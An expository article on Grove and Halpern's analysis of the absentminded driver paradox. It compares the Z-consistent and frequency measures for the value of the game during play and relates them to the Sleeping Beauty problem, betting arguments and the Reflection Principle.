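# Grove and Halpern on the expected value of games with absentmindedness

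## What puzzle were Grove and Halpern answering?

In *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (1997), Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern considered games in which a player can face the same decision twice and be unable to tell the two occasions apart. They argued that, without additional assumptions, the expected value of such a game to a player in the middle of play, meaning the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is not well defined. Nobody disputes how to calculate it before play begins. The problem arises during play, when the player does not know how far the game has gone.

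Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Grove were replying to two economists, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein described a driver who seems to have good reason to abandon his plan on the road, although the plan was the best available and nothing unforeseen has happened. The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* dedicated a special issue to their work (Halpern 2018), which included Grove and Halpern's reply. They held that under some reasonable assumptions the driver has no reason to change his mind. Other assumptions support Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations but, in Grove and Halpern's view, remove the appearance of paradox.

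### The driver and his highway

In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a man sits in a bar planning his drive home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads to his home, for a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1.

The driver knows he is absentminded. When he reaches an intersection, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one, so he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who find this hard to believe with only two exits imagine the seventeenth intersection instead. The driver is also not allowed to keep track with an outside aid, such as a tally on the dashboard.

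Game theorists draw such a situation as a tree, here with the two intersections labeled X and Y. The driver first reaches X, where he either exits to A, for a payoff of 0, or continues to Y. At Y he either exits to B, for a payoff of 4, or continues to C, for a payoff of 1. There is only one player, so "game" here means a decision problem spread over time.

The tree represents the driver's ignorance with information sets. An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart when at one of them. X and Y form one information set because the driver, at either point, knows only that he is at one of the two. A plan can assign only one rule of behaviour to each information set, so he cannot carry out the plan "continue at X, exit at Y", even though it would take him home every time.

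A player who sees how a coin falls and later forgets confuses two points on different paths through the tree, one for heads and one for tails, and any single play of the game passes through only one of them. The driver's kind of forgetting is stranger than most, because the two points the driver confuses, X and Y, lie on the same path. The only way to reach Y is through X. Piccione and Rubinstein used the name absentmindedness for cases in which a single path meets the same information set more than once. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in a set of test problems for computer algorithms.

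The puzzle concerns a game with one player and one information set, which is about as small as a game can be. In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997), another contributor to the debate, found it hard to believe that such a small game had drawn so many ideas from so many eminent people.

### The plan made in the bar

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomize his choice. He can plan either to always exit, in which case he leaves at X and gets 0, or to always continue, in which case he reaches the motel and gets 1. So he plans to continue, even though he won't get home.

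The driver can do better by tossing a coin at each intersection, because the coin may then send him past X and off at Y. Tossing it once in the bar to choose between the two plans does not help, because his expected payoff is then an average of 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1. A rule that gives the probability of each action at an information set, with a fresh random draw at every visit, is called a behavioural strategy. The driver's behavioural strategy is a single number, p, the probability of continuing.

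The table shows the probability of each outcome for a given p, calculated from the start of the trip (or, equivalently, from X) and from Y.

| Outcome | Payoff | Probability from the start or X | Probability from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the disastrous area | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| B, home | 4 | p(1 − p) | 1 − p |
| C, the motel | 1 | p² | p |

Multiplying payoffs by the probabilities from the start gives the ex ante value of the strategy, meaning its expected payoff before play begins:

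4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best strategy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection. The driver then ends up in the disastrous area one time in three, at home two times in nine and at the motel four times in nine, and the ex ante value is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection is nearly as good, with a value of 1.25.

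In a one-player game, randomizing can do better than every deterministic choice only if the player is absentminded. Without absentmindedness, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one information set, so some action taken with certainty is always at least as good as a random choice. The driver's formula contains p², and so is not linear, because he applies the same rule twice on one path. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to the mathematician John Isbell, who published it in 1957.

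### Second thoughts at the intersection

In the version without coins, the driver reaches an intersection having planned to continue. He knows that this plan takes him through both X and Y, so he assigns probability one half to being at each. If he exits here, he is equally likely to get 0 or 4, for an expected payoff of 2. Continuing takes him to the motel, worth 1. He now wants to exit, contrary to the plan he made in the bar.

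But this reasoning has a problem, which Piccione and Rubinstein also pointed out. A driver who exits now because of it would also have exited at X. That means he never reached Y, so he must be at X, where exiting is the worst thing he can do. He should therefore continue, and the argument starts again.

Coins do not remove the conflict. Let α (alpha) be the probability that the driver gives to being at X. If he is at X, the whole trip is still ahead of him and his prospects are the same as they were in the bar. If he is at Y, the danger of the first exit is behind him, and the last column of the table applies. Putting the two together, a strategy p has an expected payoff of

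α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)]

The slope with respect to p is 7α − 3 − 6αp, so the best choice is p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or p = 0 where that fraction is negative. If the driver is certain that he is at X, so that α = 1, he should continue with probability 2/3, as before. This probability falls as α falls. At α = 1/2 it is 1/6, and at α = 3/7 or below he should always exit.

His original plan therefore remains the best only if he is sure that he has not yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that belief unreasonable. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 gets to Y two-thirds as often as he gets to X, so they set α at 3/5. The formula is then highest at p = 1/3. By this reckoning, keeping to the plan is worth 8/5 and switching is worth 9/5, so he should exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3.

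The calculation treats the past and the future differently, and much of the later argument depends on this difference. The driver's belief about where he is comes from the old plan, and he holds it fixed while he compares alternatives. The new p applies to everything still to come, so if he is at X now, he will also use it at Y. Piccione and Rubinstein called this test time consistency, and the best plan fails it.

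### Why it looked like a paradox

Economists have two standard explanations for why people depart from their plans, and neither fits the driver. The first is that tastes change, as when somebody resolves to skip dessert and then sees the trolley. But the driver ranks home, motel and disaster exactly as he did in the bar. The second is that people learn something new, as when a walker who planned to cross the hills hears a storm forecast and takes the valley road. But the driver was certain when he made his plan that he would come to an intersection, so coming to one is hardly news.

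Piccione and Rubinstein found it paradoxical that two seemingly safe principles could clash. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when carrying it out, unless their information or tastes have changed. The second is that a person should always do whatever has the highest expected payoff, given their beliefs at the time. These principles cannot conflict in games of perfect recall, where players forget nothing they have known or done. It is well known that in those games a strategy is the best one in advance if and only if it still looks best at every point the player reaches. But for the driver without coins, sticking to the plan leads to the motel, while maximising expected payoff leads to the exit.

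Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that commitment to the best ex ante strategy is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and that they had no firm view of how to resolve the paradox. They could not say where a seemingly sound argument for taking the exit failed. Some readers doubted that there was anything to resolve. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accepted that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but denied that any inconsistency follows.

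### A change of plan and a change of value

The example has two separate oddities: the driver comes to prefer a different plan, and the value of a single, unchanged plan seems to change. Schwarz (2008) mentions both in *The Absentminded Driver*, saying that the driver appears to be led to a course of action that he had recognised as worse, and also to expect a payoff that he did not previously expect from the same decision.

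Either one can occur without the other. In the version without coins, the plan to continue is worth 1 in the bar and still worth 1 at X and at Y, because it always ends at the motel. But exiting, which is worth nothing in the bar, looks better at X or Y.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe the reverse case, in which somebody rides in a car that exits or continues with probability 1/2 at each intersection. The passenger cannot influence the car and, like the driver, cannot tell X from Y. The probability of ending at C is 1/4 at the start and, by their reckoning, 1/3 at an intersection. Offered a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car gets to C, the passenger should refuse it at the start, where it loses $5 on average, but buy it at X, where it seems to gain $3.33. Yet the passenger knew from the start that the car would reach X, and has no plan that could be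 at fault. Aumann and colleagues insist that this is an entirely different issue from the driver's conflict between planning and acting.

When the driver can use coins to randomize, his case has both features. In the bar, his plan to continue with probability 2/3 was worth 4/3. At an intersection, with α = 3/5, the same plan is worth 8/5 before he considers any alternative, although he has only driven to a place he knew he would reach.

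Grove and Halpern addressed this rise in value. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to the various responses, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report that Grove and Halpern called it the "expectation paradox" and sought only to compare the payoffs of a fixed strategy before and during play. Lipman also treats it as a paradox that Grove and Halpern had noted, with its own resolution.

Piccione and Rubinstein's argument for changing the plan depends on comparing expected payoffs at an intersection, where each payoff is the value of a strategy to a player in the middle of play. Grove and Halpern objected to that step because one trip can bring the driver to the same information set twice. They argued that until someone specifies how he should assign probabilities in that case, neither the old plan nor any new one has a definite expected payoff, so the plans can't be compared.

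## What is the game worth to a driver who is already on the road?

Suppose someone in the bar offers the driver 4/3 to give up the trip. This is the ex ante value of his best plan, so he should think the offer fair. If he sets off instead and gets the same offer at an intersection, he turns it down, because by Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation the trip is worth 8/5 to him there. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Grove and Halpern described his position in these terms.

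Grove and Halpern objected that valuing the game at 8/5 in the middle of play depends on further assumptions. Under some reasonable assumptions, the game is still worth 4/3 to a driver who is already on the road.

### Reaching an intersection and being at one

The driver's strategy determines the probability of each complete path, from the start of the trip to A, B or C, and therefore of any set of these paths. The event that he reaches Y, for example, consists of the paths to B and C, so its probability is p. The event that he reaches X consists of all three paths, so its probability is 1. If p = 2/3, the two probabilities add up to 5/3. The sum can exceed 1 because a driver who reaches Y has also reached X.

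Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, take this language of reaching a point from Grove and Halpern. They contrast the probability of reaching a point with the probability of being there now, which Piccione and Rubinstein wanted. The probabilities of being at each point now must add up to one, since the driver can only be in one place at a time.

But "I am now at X" does not pick out a set of complete paths, because on a trip that ends at home it is true at one intersection and false at the next. The strategy alone therefore does not give it a probability. This problem does not arise without absentmindedness, because each path then passes through an information set at most once, so anyone who knew the path would also know the point in that set.

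Grove and Halpern therefore used a finer set of possibilities, as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it. Each possibility is a pair (z, x), where z is a complete path and x is a point on it. The driver is at an intersection in five of these pairs: (A, X), (B, X), (B, Y), (C, X) and (C, Y). In (B, Y), for example, the driver is at Y and is about to turn off for home. There is no pair (A, Y), because a driver who ends up in the disastrous area never gets to Y.

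If each pair has the payoff of its path, the value of the game to a driver at an intersection is the average payoff over the five pairs, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating this average requires a rule for turning the probability of a path into probabilities for the pairs on it.

### Two ways to share out the probability

Let P(z) be the probability of a complete path under the driver's strategy, and n(z) the number of times that the path meets the information set. For the driver, n is 1 for the path to A and 2 for the paths to B and C. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Grove and Halpern compared two rules. The Z-consistent measure divides each path's probability equally among its visits:

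q(z, x) = P(z) / n(z)

The frequency measure gives every visit the full probability of its path, and then rescales so that the total is one:

q(z, x) = P(z) / N, where N is the sum of n(z)P(z) over all paths

N is the average number of intersections that the driver comes to on a trip, which is 1 + p.

Piccione and Rubinstein had defined two kinds of belief that match these measures. They called a belief consistent with a strategy if it gives each point in the information set a probability proportional to the player's chance of reaching it. The driver reaches X with probability 1 and Y with probability p, so a consistent belief puts him at X with probability 1/(1 + p), as the frequency measure does. They warned that the formula only looks like Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities given new information, because the denominator can exceed one under absentmindedness.

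Their other definition, Z-consistency, divides the probability of each complete path equally among the points on it where the player has to act. The driver is then at X with probability 1 − p/2. If he tosses a fair coin at each intersection, the probability of being at X is 2/3 with consistent beliefs and 3/4 with Z-consistent ones. Piccione and Rubinstein used consistent beliefs in their analysis, but they also found Z-consistency reasonable and had no firm view about which was right.

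Another of their examples shows the difference more clearly. Nature first tosses a fair coin. After heads, the player makes one decision. After tails, he makes one decision and then a second if he continues at the first. He cannot tell the three occasions apart. If he always continues, consistent beliefs give each occasion probability 1/3, while Z-consistent beliefs give 1/2 to the occasion after heads and 1/4 to each of the two after tails.

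Piccione and Rubinstein also derived the probabilities of 1/3 from a larger space, in which each possibility combines a coin result with a time. The coin lands heads or tails and the time is one or two, which gives four combinations with a probability of 1/4 each. After heads, the game is over by time two, so a player facing the decision can rule that combination out. The other three remain equally likely. The same method works for the driver, who can rule out being in the disastrous area at time two because he is at an intersection.

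Philosophers know the coin example from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga took up in 2000. Researchers put a woman to sleep and wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with a drug that makes her forget each waking. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. The frequency measure gives 1/3 and the Z-consistent measure gives 1/2. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) therefore call the frequency measure "generalized thirding" and the Z-consistent measure "generalized double halving" in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

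Tewolde and colleagues prove that the two measures are identical in games without absentmindedness. They can also agree in games with absentmindedness. Halpern shows that this happens exactly when all the paths that meet the information set and have positive probability meet it the same number of times. A driver who always continues satisfies this condition, because his only possible path goes through both intersections. Under both measures, he is at X with probability 1/2 and the game has a value of 1, as it does in the bar.

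### The best plan, worked through

Under the best plan, p = 2/3, the driver reaches A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9, and encounters 5/3 intersections on average. The table shows both measures for the five pairs.

| Pair | Payoff | Probability of the path | Z-consistent measure | Frequency measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, X) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| (B, X) | 4 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
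| (B, Y) | 4 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| (C, X) | 1 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| (C, Y) | 1 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| **Probability of being at X** | | | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| **Value of the game** | | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

Under the Z-consistent measure, the driver's valuation does not change when he reaches an intersection, so he has no reason to refuse the offer of 4/3. The frequency measure gives Piccione and Rubinstein's figures: a probability of 3/5 that he is at X and a value of 8/5 for the game.

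The extra value comes from the frequency measure's different probabilities for the outcomes, which are found by adding up the pairs on each path. The probability of ending up in the disastrous area falls from 1/3 to 1/5, while that of getting home rises from 2/9 to 4/15 and that of ending at the motel from 4/9 to 8/15. Reaching a point in the information set thus changes the driver's estimate of how the trip will end, which Grove and Halpern called the "probabilistic version of the paradox", according to Piccione and Rubinstein. The passenger described by Aumann and colleagues used the same measure, which raised the probability of ending at C from 1/4 to 1/3.

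The frequency measure counts a path twice if the driver reaches two intersections on it, so long paths get extra weight. In this game, the short path is also the worst one. If instead home were at the first exit and the disastrous area at the second, and the driver still continued with probability 2/3, the trip's value would fall from 16/9 in the bar to 4/3 at an intersection.

So 8/5 is an average over arrivals at intersections, while 4/3 is an average over trips. The two need not be equal, just as the average class size at a school need not equal the class size that pupils experience on average. This is one way to understand Grove and Halpern's claim that the assumptions behind Piccione and Rubinstein's figures also remove the appearance of paradox. The driver gets a different figure because he is averaging over something else, not because he has changed his mind about the value of anything.

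### Why the Z-consistent measure keeps the value at 4/3

The agreement between the bar and the road does not depend on the driver's particular payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that the Z-consistent measure always returns the ex ante value if the payoff of a pair is the payoff of its path. The proof is short when the player is sure to reach the information set. Take any path z, with payoff u(z). It appears in n(z) pairs, each with probability P(z)/n(z), so together these pairs contribute

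n(z) × P(z)/n(z) × u(z) = P(z)u(z)

to the value of the game. This is exactly what the path contributes to the ex ante value. Adding up over all paths gives the ex ante value itself. The path to the driver's home, for instance, contributes 2/9 × 4 = 8/9 in the bar. On the road it contributes 1/9 × 4 twice, which is also 8/9.

Under the frequency measure, n(z) does not cancel because each visit is weighted by the full probability of its path. The paths to home and to the motel therefore contribute 8/9 and 4/9 twice each, for a total of 8/3. Dividing by N = 5/3 gives an expected value of 8/5.

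If some paths miss the information set, a player who reaches it can rule them out. The Z-consistent measure drops those paths and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The value may then differ from the ex ante value, which is unsurprising because the player has learned something.

The proof works for any division, equal or not, in which the shares of each path add up to the path's probability. Halpern notes that the results he later proved for this way of assigning probabilities also hold however one divides the probability between the visits.

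### What the equal split costs

Under the Z-consistent measure, a driver at X has a 1/2 chance of exiting there, even though his strategy is to exit with probability 1/3. He is at X in three of the five pairs, whose probabilities of 1/3, 1/9 and 2/9 add up to 2/3. He exits there only in (A, X), which has probability 1/3, and 1/3 divided by 2/3 is 1/2. The two chances differ because the path to A visits only X, so all of its probability is assigned to X, while the paths to B and C also visit Y and have half of their probability assigned there.

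The problem remains even if the driver assumes nothing about where he is. He exits at the present intersection in two of the pairs, (A, X) and (B, Y), and under the Z-consistent measure their probabilities add up to 4/9. But he knows that the randomizing device he is about to use will tell him to exit with probability 1/3. Under the frequency measure, these pairs have probabilities 1/5 and 2/15, which add up to 1/3 and so match the device.

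For this reason the driver cannot take α = 2/3 from the Z-consistent measure and put it into the payoff formula that Piccione and Rubinstein used at the intersection. With p = 2/3 the formula gives a trip from X a value of 4/3 and a trip from Y a value of 2, and so the result is

2/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/9

which is the value under neither measure. The figure of 4/3 for a trip from X assumes that he exits there with probability 1/3. Under the Z-consistent measure his chances from X are 1/2 for the disastrous area, 1/6 for home and 1/3 for the motel, so the trip from there is worth only 1. Using 1 instead of 4/3 brings the total back to 4/3.

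Piccione and Rubinstein remarked that their example remains paradoxical under either definition of belief. This is true with their formula, because both definitions give the driver some chance of being at Y. But when the formula takes his beliefs about where he is from the Z-consistent measure, it takes his chances of exiting from the strategy, and the two are inconsistent.

If the driver follows his strategy's probabilities at both intersections, a trip is worth 4/3 from X and 2 from Y, so his average is above 4/3 if he gives Y any probability. To keep his valuation at 4/3, he must either be certain that he is at X, which Piccione and Rubinstein thought unreasonable, or accept exit probabilities that differ from those in his strategy.

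Halpern discussed the same oddity in the Sleeping Beauty problem and did not think it counted against the measure. With an equal split, the probability of heads given that it is Monday, the day of the first waking, is 2/3, although the coin is fair. Halpern answered that Beauty never learns that it is Monday. In an enlarged version of the problem that he described, she sometimes does, and the same rule then gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

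The same is true for the driver. If he sometimes saw a signpost marking X, seeing it would put him in a new information set that no path passes through more than once. Under the Z-consistent measure, his chance of exiting there would then be 1/3, the same as in his strategy.

This answer seems less convincing for the 4/9, because the driver does know that he is about to randomize. An older version of the rule, which Halpern developed with Mark Tuttle, avoids the problem by giving a probability only to the path as a whole and none to the separate points on it. The game is still worth 4/3 on the road, but the driver then has no probability for being at X or for exiting at the intersection in front of him.

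## Which way of assigning the probabilities is right?

Both measures start from the same probabilities for complete paths, so facts about the highway or the driver's coins can't settle which is right. People argue for one or the other from long-run frequencies, bets and how beliefs ought to change over time. Many of these arguments come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Similarly, the driver reaches the information set once on the trip to the disastrous area and twice on his longer trips.

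### Counting trips or counting intersections

Suppose the driver makes his trip 900 times, continuing with probability 2/3, and the results match the probabilities exactly. He ends up in the disastrous area 300 times, at home 200 times and at the motel 400 times. He arrives at X 900 times and at Y 600 times, for a total of 1,500 arrivals. Of these, 60% are at X and 20% belong to trips that end in disaster, which match the probabilities under the frequency measure. Piccione and Rubinstein defended their consistent beliefs on this ground. They argued that the driver's belief that he is at X should equal the long-run proportion of his arrivals that are at X.

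But the fraction of trips that end in disaster, one third, is also a long-run frequency. Even the Z-consistent probability of being at X matches a frequency. If you pick one of the 900 trips at random, and then one of the intersections on that trip at random, you get X two times in three.

Halpern made the same point about Sleeping Beauty. For someone who always knows the time, the frequency of heads is one half whether one counts trials or moments within them. For Beauty, the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of her wakings occur in those experiments. One therefore has to decide whether to count experiments or wakings before appealing to frequency.

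Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, argues that only experiments should count. In a game that pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the winnings come from heads in the long run, yet nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. Zhang thinks counting wakings is the same mistake, because it treats the weight of an outcome as its probability. The comparison is not quite fair, because the driver wonders which intersection he is at, whereas a gambler has no reason to wonder which of his dollars he is holding.

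Zhang also describes an example by Berry Groisman in which the two answers fit different questions. An experimenter tosses a coin repeatedly, putting one green ball into a box after each heads and two red balls after each tails. The experimenter puts in a green ball after half of the tosses, but after many tosses, a third of the balls in the box are green. Groisman thought that asking Beauty about the coin was like drawing a ball from the box, while Zhang thinks it is like asking which color the experimenter put in after the last toss.

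### What a ticket is worth

Bets might seem to offer a firmer test, since someone wins money. Halpern reports that he and Grove considered bets in detail for the driver in 1997, and says that much the same comments apply to Beauty.

Suppose that at each waking someone asks Beauty how the coin landed and pays her $1 for a correct answer. Always saying "tails" earns her $1 per experiment on average, and always saying "heads" earns 50 cents. She should act as if tails were twice as likely, even if she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. But if she can earn at most $1 per experiment, and gets 50 cents for correctly saying "tails" at only one of the two wakings, she has no reason to prefer either answer. In a third version, she gets the offer at only one waking, and if the coin lands tails, an adversary chooses which one. Halpern thought this version more suitable if she wants to be right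 at the current waking, perhaps because she will have no other chance to bet.

The same distinction separates the driver's two valuations. If a ticket pays whatever the trip pays (0, 4 or 1) and he can buy one per trip, he breaks even at a price of 4/3. If he instead buys one at every intersection, he holds two tickets on each trip that ends at home or at the motel. On average he then buys 5/3 tickets per trip and gets back 8/3, so the break-even price is 8/5. Each measure gives the right price for one way of selling tickets. This fits Grove and Halpern's claim that the value of the game is not well defined without further assumptions.

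An offer to buy the driver out of the trip is different again, because he can accept it only once. Suppose he can quit for 1.50 at any intersection. If he always accepts, he gets 1.50 on every trip. If he refuses because he values the trip at 8/5, he gets 4/3 on average. A standing policy on such offers should therefore compare them with 4/3, even though he hears them on the road.

Halpern's third version is harder to arrange for the driver than for Beauty. Beauty's coin can land before she first wakes, so an experimenter who has seen it can pick one waking from each experiment. But when the driver comes to X, nobody knows whether he will reach Y, so a seller who wants to make exactly one offer per trip must always make it at X. A driver who knows this also knows where he is. If the seller instead tosses a fair coin beforehand to choose between X and Y, some trips end before he can make an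 offer. A driver who gets an offer is then at X with probability 3/5, and the ticket is worth 8/5 to him. So a single offer supports the Z-consistent probability of 2/3 only if the seller can foresee how the trip will end.

The forgetful passenger faces a similar choice over the $30 ticket on a $100 prize at C, a bad buy at the start but a good one at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues explain this by noting that the ticket is worth only $25 at X but $50 at Y. The passenger cannot buy at Y alone, because the two look the same, but buying at both still pays:

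| Where the car ends up | Probability | Tickets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| C | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

The average gain is $5 per trip. A passenger who used the Z-consistent measure to decide on each purchase would still put the chance of C at 1/4, refuse the ticket and miss the gain.

A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection breaks even if each ticket costs $33.33. Aumann and colleagues infer that the passenger's probabilities for X and Y must be 2/3 and 1/3, the same values the frequency measure gives. But this inference depends on every ticket paying out. If only one ticket per trip counted, the fair price would be $25, both at the start and on the road.

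### Bets that lose whatever happens

Philosophers often test beliefs with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to the believer but together lose money whatever happens. Piccione and Rubinstein came close to constructing one against Z-consistent beliefs. In their coin example, a player who always continues makes one decision after heads and two after tails. At each decision, someone offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses him $1 if it landed tails. Z-consistent beliefs give heads a probability of 1/2, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But after tails he accepts twice and loses $2, so he loses 45 cents per game on average. With the frequency measure, he would expect to lose 30 cents on each bet and would refuse. Piccione and Rubinstein called this only "a sort of" money pump, and the player does come out ahead when the coin lands heads.

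Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, used a true Dutch book to argue that Beauty's probability for heads should be 1/3. Halpern described Hitchcock's bets and then constructed a second set, on which a Beauty who assigns 1/3 loses money.

| Beauty's probability for heads on waking | Bet before the experiment | Bet at each waking | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
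| 1/2 | Pay $15 to get $30 if tails | Pay $10 to get $20 if heads | −15 + 10 = −$5 | 15 − 10 − 10 = −$5 |
| 1/3 | Pay $15 to get $30 if heads | Pay $20 to get $30 if tails, counted once per experiment | 15 − 20 = −$5 | −15 + 10 = −$5 |

Zhang says that Hitchcock refuted the Dutch book against 1/3 by showing that it involves deception. That charge does not fit the bets in the table, because Beauty knows in advance that the second one counts only once. It better fits a scheme with bets on Monday but not on Tuesday, because such a scheme exploits information that Beauty lacks. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, credits this objection to Hitchcock.

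Another weakness of both sets of bets is that Beauty can see the trap and decline if she considers how often each bet counts. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2 and knows that she will bet the same way at every waking, she can see that Hitchcock's second bet wins $10 after heads and loses $20 after tails. If she gives heads 1/3, she can see that two purchases after tails bring her a single gain of $10, or $5 per waking, which does not make up for the risk of losing $20. Whether she should reason about both wakings together depends on her decision rule as well as her probabilities. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* reports a view that degrees of belief and betting odds can differ in such cases. Its author rejects that view but still denies that a Dutch book shows that a Beauty who answers 1/2 is irrational.

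Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that all these arguments ignore how much money Beauty has. Someone who keeps making even bets of a fixed size eventually goes bankrupt. Abramowitz therefore lets her stake a fraction of her wealth at even odds, carries her winnings over between experiments and looks for the stake that makes her wealth grow fastest in the long run. Staking everything on tails at every opportunity gives the highest average wealth, four times what she started with, but it ruins her the first time the coin lands heads. Her wealth grows fastest if she bets nothing beforehand and stakes a third of it on tails at each waking.

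Beauty gets this answer from either point of view. Before the experiment, she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts its bet twice. On waking, she gives tails 2/3 and counts the bet once. If b is the fraction she stakes, both calculations lead her to maximise

log(1 − b) + 2 log(1 + b)

which is highest at b = 1/3. Her stake therefore does not reveal which probability she holds.

Abramowitz also proves that a Beauty who assigns heads probability 1/3 on waking, and accepts only bets that should make her wealth grow, is safe from Dutch books, while one who assigns it 1/2 is not. This strengthens Hitchcock's argument only for bets that pay at every waking, and so not for Halpern's second set, in which the waking bet counts once per experiment.

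### Changing one's mind without news

Halpern concluded that frequencies and bets could support either measure. His case for dividing a path's probability among its visits rests on how beliefs should change over time. Under the standard rule, conditioning, a person who learns something drops the possibilities it rules out and rescales the rest, keeping their ratios. Beauty knew that she would wake, so waking rules out neither heads nor tails, and her probability for heads should stay at 1/2. The frequency measure lowers it to 1/3. It similarly lowers the driver's probability of disaster when he comes to an intersection.

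A more extreme version makes the shift harder to accept. Suppose that heads has a probability of 0.99, and that the researchers wake Beauty once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. She goes to sleep almost certain of heads, but she knows that if she uses the frequency measure, she will be almost certain of tails when she wakes.

This conflicts with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. In its general form, the principle requires a person's probability for an event to lie within the range of probabilities they might have for it at a given later time. If Beauty knows on Sunday that she will give heads 1/3 on Monday however the coin lands, the principle requires her to give it 1/3 already, even though the coin is fair.

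Halpern proved that people with perfect recall who divide each path's probability among its visits always update by conditioning and satisfy the principle. His definition of perfect recall is lenient. A person's present state must determine the sequence of different states they have been in, but several moments in the same state count as one. Beauty qualifies if the model leaves out the time she spends asleep, and the driver qualifies because he is in the same state at X and Y. Halpern therefore attributed the puzzle more to not knowing the time than to forgetting.

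The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In an example by John Collins, which Halpern discusses, a prisoner has two clocks set an hour apart and knows that one of them is right. The lights go out at midnight if a fair coin has landed heads. Suppose the slower clock is right and the time is 11:30. The prisoner sees that the lights are on, so he can rule out the case where the faster clock is right and the coin landed heads. Of the three equally likely cases that remain, one has heads, so his probability for heads is 1/3. If the faster clock is right, his probability at 11:30 is still 1/2. He therefore knows in advance that by 11:30 his probability may fall but cannot rise. The two measures agree here, and the principle holds only because 1/2 is at the edge of the permitted range.

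For people who really forget things, the principle can fail under either measure, as Halpern accepted. Aumann and colleagues give an example in which a passenger's probability of arriving at C is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later. No path passes through the same information set twice, so the measures again agree. The probability can change in this way if there are three equally likely routes, where one passes through a first information set, another passes through a second, and the route to C passes through both. At either set, the passenger can rule out one of the other two routes.

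### A case with two coins

Conitzer shows that Halpern's rule can itself violate the Reflection Principle in a case where the frequency measure satisfies it. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. On Monday they wake Beauty and show her the first coin. On Tuesday they wake her again, with no memory of Monday, and show her the second. She cannot tell which day it is, and each time she must judge how likely it is that the two coins match.

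On Sunday, her probability that the coins match is 1/2, and seeing one fair coin seems to give her no information about whether it matches the other. But if she sees heads, Halpern's rule drops the path with two tails and leaves three equally likely paths, only one of which has matching coins. Her probability of a match falls to 1/3, and by symmetry the same happens if she sees tails. The frequency measure counts the wakings at which she might see heads. Two are on the path with two heads, and one is on each of the two paths with one head and one tail, so the probability of a match stays at 1/2.

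Halpern's theorem still holds, because this Beauty lacks perfect recall even by his definition. On Tuesday she may have forgotten seeing a different result on Monday. But in this example his rule has the fault he found in the frequency measure. In a further variant by Conitzer, the researchers tell her the day a little later. Halpern's rule then moves her probability for a match from 1/3 back to 1/2, whichever day it is. She can foresee this change while awake, and she forgets nothing before it happens.

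Beauty could repair the rule by treating her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings on the actual path, including those at which she sees something different. This gives a probability of 1/2 for a match. But if the researchers wake her only when the day's coin has landed heads, the same method gives 1/3. Her answer on seeing heads therefore depends on whether they would have woken her had the coin landed tails.

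Conitzer also doubts that the frequency measure violates the principle in the original problem. The complaint is about Beauty's belief on Monday, but she cannot tell Monday from Tuesday. On Tuesday after heads she is asleep, and if she could notice this, she would be certain of heads. Across the four combinations of day and coin result, she would give heads a probability of 1/3 in three and 1 in the fourth, which averages to 1/2. Adam Elga, who argued for 1/3, instead accepted the conflict and saw Sleeping Beauty as a counterexample to the principle.

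Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, turns this into an argument from conditioning. Suppose that Beauty dreams early on both Monday and Tuesday and can reason while she dreams. She does not know the day, and nothing that depends on the coin has happened yet, so she gives each of the four combinations of day and result a probability of 1/4. Then the researchers wake her. This rules out Tuesday after heads and leaves three equally likely combinations, so the probability of heads becomes 1/3. Waking does give her new information, because she had not been certain that the researchers would wake her today.

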